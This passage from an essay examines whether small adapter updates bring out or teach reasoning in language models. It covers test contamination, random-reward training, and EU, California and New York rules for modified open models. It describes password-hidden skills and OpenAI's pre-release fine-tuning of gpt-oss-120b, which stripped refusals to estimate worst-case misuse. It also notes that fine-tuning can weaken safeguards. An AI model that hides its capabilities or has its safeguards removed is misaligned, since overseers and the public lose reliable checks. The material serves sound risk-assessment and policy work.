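The main experiments varied the pretraining data, not the size of the update, but the amount of information in the rewards can be used to estimate roughly how small the update could be. With 200,000 problems and 6 attempts at each, the rewards supplied at most 1.2 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 600,000 parameters, or 0.6% of the model's size, could hold that much. The gains would therefore probably fit in a small update, even though they went beyond what the base model could do in 128 attempts.

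### One adapter, many stages of pretraining

Mao and colleagues came closer to testing this by training the same size of adapter on 37 copies of OLMo-2 7B, saved at different points in its training. Each run trained a rank-8 adapter for 500 steps on synthetic arithmetic problems, with four attempts per step, so the rewards supplied at most 2,000 bits of information.

With correct rewards, a copy of the model from early in pretraining (34 billion tokens) improved by only 0.4 percentage points on average, while a copy from the end of pretraining (about 3.9 trillion tokens) improved from 2.5% to 82%. The same adapter was large enough to produce the second gain, so its size can't explain the early copy's small gain.

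The result also depended on the skill. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, the model scored 97.5% on a task of combining invented facts from the prompt, such as who someone's teacher is and where that teacher lives. Guessing would score 25%. The same copy of the model scored only 8.5% on arithmetic.

This is good evidence that a small update works only when the base model already contributes a lot. But it doesn't show that the early copy needed a larger update. Full fine-tuning with the same rewards might have failed too, because that copy may have produced too few correct answers to learn from. Mao and colleagues also didn't choose the data each copy was pretrained on, so we can't tell which part of pretraining made the difference.

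### Answers the model has already seen

A base model can also have the answers to a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for signs of this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. The table gives the percentage of problems for which a model reproduced the rest of the question word for word:

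| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each question. Its training data therefore almost certainly included many of the problems, probably with solutions.

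Memorised answers may explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when researchers trained it with random rewards in 2025. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

Wu and colleagues tested the memory explanation by generating new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts, so it was learning more than how to recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes gains from wrong rewards to memorised answers.

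Other explanations don't require memorised answers:

- **Format:** Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when they put questions in its official chat format. Much of its apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought it back to its score without that format.
- **Clipping:** GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% either way. A token that starts at 85% would have to pass 102% to reach the upper limit, so the limit never holds it back. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.
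- **Model strength:** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains. A stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

Some copies of OLMo-2 improved with random rewards on newly generated problems, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens, leaving only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the layout of the prompt. Neither the questions nor the rewards could teach the model arithmetic, yet the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the researchers removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%.

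The best run isn't typical, but a gain of 48 points on 200 test problems is too large to be luck. This is some of the clearest evidence of elicitation, since the training did little more than indicate what kind of task to do. The model had already trained on similar word problems, though not these ones, so the update could draw on a skill it already had.

### Which results on small updates this weakens

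Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, matters most for Qwen models on older tests. Morris and colleagues used several of these tests in their experiment on harder problems, as did the experiment in which steering vectors recovered nearly all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain. A tiny update may match full fine-tuning on these tests partly because both help the model recall answers, which would make the match weaker evidence about reasoning on new problems.

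This explanation fits where the 13-parameter update helped. Most of the average gain came from the AIME and the AMC, where Qwen can complete many problems from memory, and the update did little on Minerva Math, where it can complete almost none. But 196 parameters were enough for most of the gain on Minerva too, so memory can't be the only reason small updates work. Contamination could also help explain why Qwen needed fewer parameters than Llama.

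Results on Llama are safer to rely on, including Thinking Machines' report that a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Results on artificial tasks, such as combining text functions, are also safer because researchers generated the problems themselves.

### A controlled comparison of update sizes

A fuller test would compare the size of the update needed to bring out a latent capability with the size needed to teach an absent one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and as absent if it requires explicit training. This definition is hard to apply to an ordinary model, because failing to find the right prompt doesn't prove that none exists. If researchers controlled the pretraining data, they would know which capabilities the model had seen.

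They could invent two skills of similar difficulty, such as two sets of rules for replacing symbols, and pretrain two otherwise identical models:

| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Learned but hidden | Never seen |
| Model 2 | Never seen | Learned but hidden |

The experiment would then have three steps:

1. Check that both models score equally badly on both skills without the password.
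2. Train each model on each skill with updates of many sizes, from a few parameters to all the weights. Use the same demonstrations throughout and find the best learning rate for each size.
3. Find the smallest update that achieves 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

Training on demonstrations would give even a model that fails every attempt something to learn from. Each skill is hidden in one model and absent from the other, so differences in difficulty between the skills would cancel out. The models should learn the password from the start of training, because skills hidden by later fine-tuning are easier to recover.

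If the model with the hidden skill needed 100 parameters and the model without it needed a million, a small update would be good evidence of elicitation, at least for skills like these. If both needed about the same number, the size of an update would be little help in determining where the ability came from. A third model could learn the individual rules from training data that never combines them. If it needed almost as few parameters as the model with the hidden skill, a small update could mean that the model already had either the whole skill or only its parts.

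Existing studies cover parts of this comparison. Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills, Zhang and colleagues left them out of pretraining, and Mao and colleagues used the same size of adapter on models with different knowledge. Donoway and colleagues come closest to comparing the update sizes needed. They found that adapters fall behind full fine-tuning at a different number of bits per parameter when eliciting a skill than when teaching one. But recovering a hidden skill and learning an absent one may take very different numbers of bits, so those thresholds don't directly show how many parameters each would need for the same gain.

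## Rules for open models when a reasoning upgrade is a small file

Lawmakers already have to decide who is responsible for a model's reasoning ability, while researchers still disagree about where it comes from. Anyone can train an adapter for an open model and share the file, because the model's weights are public. Ward and colleagues' rank-1 adapter for a 32-billion-parameter model would take up less than 20 megabytes, compared with about 65 gigabytes for the model itself. The best *Tina* adapter, for a much smaller model, cost about $9 in 2025. An adapter works only with its own base model or a closely related one, but whoever downloads it usually has that model or can get it for free.

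The largest open models take far more money and skill to run and modify than smaller ones, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But developers can't take a model back once they release it, so *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open releases irreversible.

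### How much computation an upgrade takes

Laws on advanced AI models often measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a common approximation for language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose someone trains a 32-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens, which is about five passes through the 1,000 solutions that Ward and colleagues used:

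6 × 32 billion × 50 million ≈ 10¹⁹ operations

Qwen's developers report pretraining their Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens. For a model of the same size, that comes to:

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The pretraining therefore took about 360,000 times as much computation as the upgrade. The Commission assumes that an H100, a chip widely used in AI training, has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second and averages half that. At that average speed, one chip would finish the upgrade in about five and a half hours. A model of this size needs several chips, and they often run less efficiently, but even ten times as many chip-hours would cost less than 300 dollars at 5 dollars each. Training an adapter instead would take about a third less computation, because it doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights.

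### The one-third rule in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

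When modifiers don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the model in the example is below that threshold.

The table shows how far the 50-million-token upgrade is from each threshold:

| Threshold | Operations | Training tokens needed to reach it | Multiple of the example |
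|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the original compute | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 6 trillion | 120,000 |
| Fallback, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 170 billion | 3,500 |
| Fallback, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 17 trillion | 350,000 |

Oddly, the fallback means that someone who can't estimate this model's original compute faces a threshold 35 times lower than someone who can. The Commission had considered a much lower threshold for modifiers. Its draft set it at around 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The upgrade would have been about 300 times too small to meet even that threshold.

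The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission adds that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Even then, they usually have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

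The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. This matters because the compute criterion can conflict with the principle behind it. The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to change a model significantly, but a smaller one could too. Ward and colleagues' adapter, which more than doubled a model's AIME score, arguably changed its capabilities a great deal.

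The compute count also leaves out much of what a stronger model contributes. Under the guidelines, someone who trains an adapter on DeepSeek R1's solutions doesn't have to count the compute used to train R1. But when developers merge the weights of several models, the Commission includes the compute used to train those weights in the new model's total. Both methods can pass on reasoning ability, so the count depends partly on which one the modifier uses. The Commission doesn't explain how merging affects the one-third criterion.

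### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. On the most natural reading, someone who adds a small adapter to another company's frontier model isn't a frontier developer. Our 32-billion-parameter model also doesn't count as a frontier model, because it falls below the training threshold by a factor of about 29.

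Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. So a large company can take on new duties by fine-tuning its own model, but an outsider's fine-tuning of the same model doesn't create any.

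The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models that developers had distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than 5 million dollars, according to *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* by the law firm A&O Shearman. Distillation here means using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. The first version covered an ordinary frontier model only if its computing cost was more than 100 million dollars.

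The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the cost threshold and the distillation clause. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines frontier models and their developers almost exactly as California does.

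The old clause would rarely have applied to small reasoning upgrades anyway, because they cost far less than $5 million. But it did account for the fact that a model can gain capabilities from another model's output without repeating that model's training, and neither state's definition now does.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The legislature also wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further laws.

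### Fine-tuning a model before releasing it

Developers can estimate what other people could do with an open model by trying to do it themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, at least 100,000 times the cost of the *Tina* adapter. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

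The researchers used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system and compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could significantly amplify existing routes to severe harm.

In biology, fine-tuning raised the scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing requests and partly because it became more capable. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

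In cybersecurity, further training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The researchers also tried SFT on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and several ways of choosing among many attempts. None of these added more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures in cybersecurity to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon. They weren't surprised that more reinforcement learning did little, since gpt-oss had already gone through a lot of it. The result fits the elicitation view, because there may have been little ability left to bring out. It also fits the view that training can teach new skills, because 264 exercises may have been too few to do so.

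OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

The study's training data were small and incomplete, and the researchers say that further pretraining might add knowledge that reinforcement learning couldn't. They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to the models already available. A series of open models could reach a dangerous level in steps that each look small.

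The result applies to one model from 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the gap between open models and the best closed ones has narrowed considerably, so the same test on a newer model could give a different result. Tse and colleagues want developers to set stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones, since a company can monitor and restrict only a model it still controls. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

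### Where each view puts the responsibility

If small updates mostly elicit existing abilities, the original developer should test what an adapter can bring out. Testing only the released version would miss any ability that someone else could unlock for a few dollars. Failing to elicit an ability wouldn't prove that the model lacks it, but the developer knows the model best and is the only one who can act before the weights are public.

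If small updates can teach a model something new, more responsibility falls on the modifier, who may add something the developer could not have tested. Qwen2.5 came out about four months before DeepSeek R1, so Qwen's developers could not have tested the effect of training it on R1's solutions. In Li and colleagues' experiments, those solutions raised a Qwen2.5 model's AIME score much more than QwQ's solutions did. Similarly, the Commission makes the modifier responsible for a large change to a model with systemic risk, partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the change will affect the risk.

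Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions can also involve a third party, the stronger model's developer. Someone who publishes millions of these solutions may contribute more to other people's models than the person who trains an adapter.

If a small update shows only that training was efficient, regulators shouldn't infer anything from the file's size or the number of changed weights. They would have to look at the base model, the training data and what the finished model can do.

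A law that assigned blame according to whether training had elicited or taught an ability would be hard to enforce, since researchers often can't tell the two apart even in controlled experiments. Testing before release makes sense in both cases, because a dangerous ability poses the same risk and a developer who finds it can still withhold the weights.

### Compute thresholds

The Commission defends compute thresholds as simple. Training compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number, which developers can estimate before they start, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. Most people who adapt a model for translation or customer service have no new duties.

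The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. The bigger difficulty with small upgrades is that no compute threshold can separate a reasoning upgrade from other training that uses the same amount of computation. Lowering the limit to 10¹⁹ operations would cover the reasoning upgrade, but also someone who trained the same model on 50 million tokens of recipes. Thresholds work better for deciding which base models deserve close attention than for deciding which adapters do.

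### Capability tests

Regulators could instead look at what a model can do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. OpenAI argues that tests of an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. The AI Act already partly allows this approach, since the Commission can classify a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute is below the threshold.

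Capability tests would flag only the upgrades that made a model dangerous, whatever they cost, but they are harder to run well. Scores can change with the answer format, and the test problems may have been in the model's training data. The result also depends on the tester's skill and budget. OpenAI could use its own training system and outside biologists, while someone who spends 9 dollars on an adapter can't be expected to spend thousands on testing it.

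A sensible division of testing would have the original developer run the expensive tests before release and publish how close the fine-tuned model came to a dangerous level. Modifiers would need to test only if the base model was already close or if they were training it in a dangerous field. Most hobbyists would not have to test. This arrangement would depend on developers reporting honestly and repeating the tests as better training data appeared, although they could not recall the weights after release.

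### Duties on hosting sites

People usually share adapters through a few large websites, so a government could require those sites to check what they host. None of the rules described here does this. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the provider is the developer rather than the repository. California and New York place their duties on frontier developers.

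Of the proposals that Tse and colleagues describe, the one from China's standards body TC260 comes closest. It recommends that open-source developers and communities cooperate more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security obligations. This could involve hosting sites, but the proposal doesn't require anyone to inspect each upload.

The argument for such a duty is that a site can reach many modifiers at once and can often see which base model an adapter needs. It could apply extra checks to adapters for the few models that came close to a dangerous level in their developers' tests, and remove a harmful file before many people had downloaded it.

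However, a site can't tell much about what an adapter does from the file alone. It would have to run the adapter with its base model, which could cost more than training the adapter did. Uploaders could also merge the adapter into the base model's weights and share the whole model, which would hide that the adapter was ever a separate file. A determined person doesn't need the site, because a 6-megabyte adapter fits in an email and Morris and colleagues' 26-byte update would fit in a text message. Duties on hosts would therefore mostly limit the spread of careless or openly harmful upgrades, and would do little to stop private sharing.
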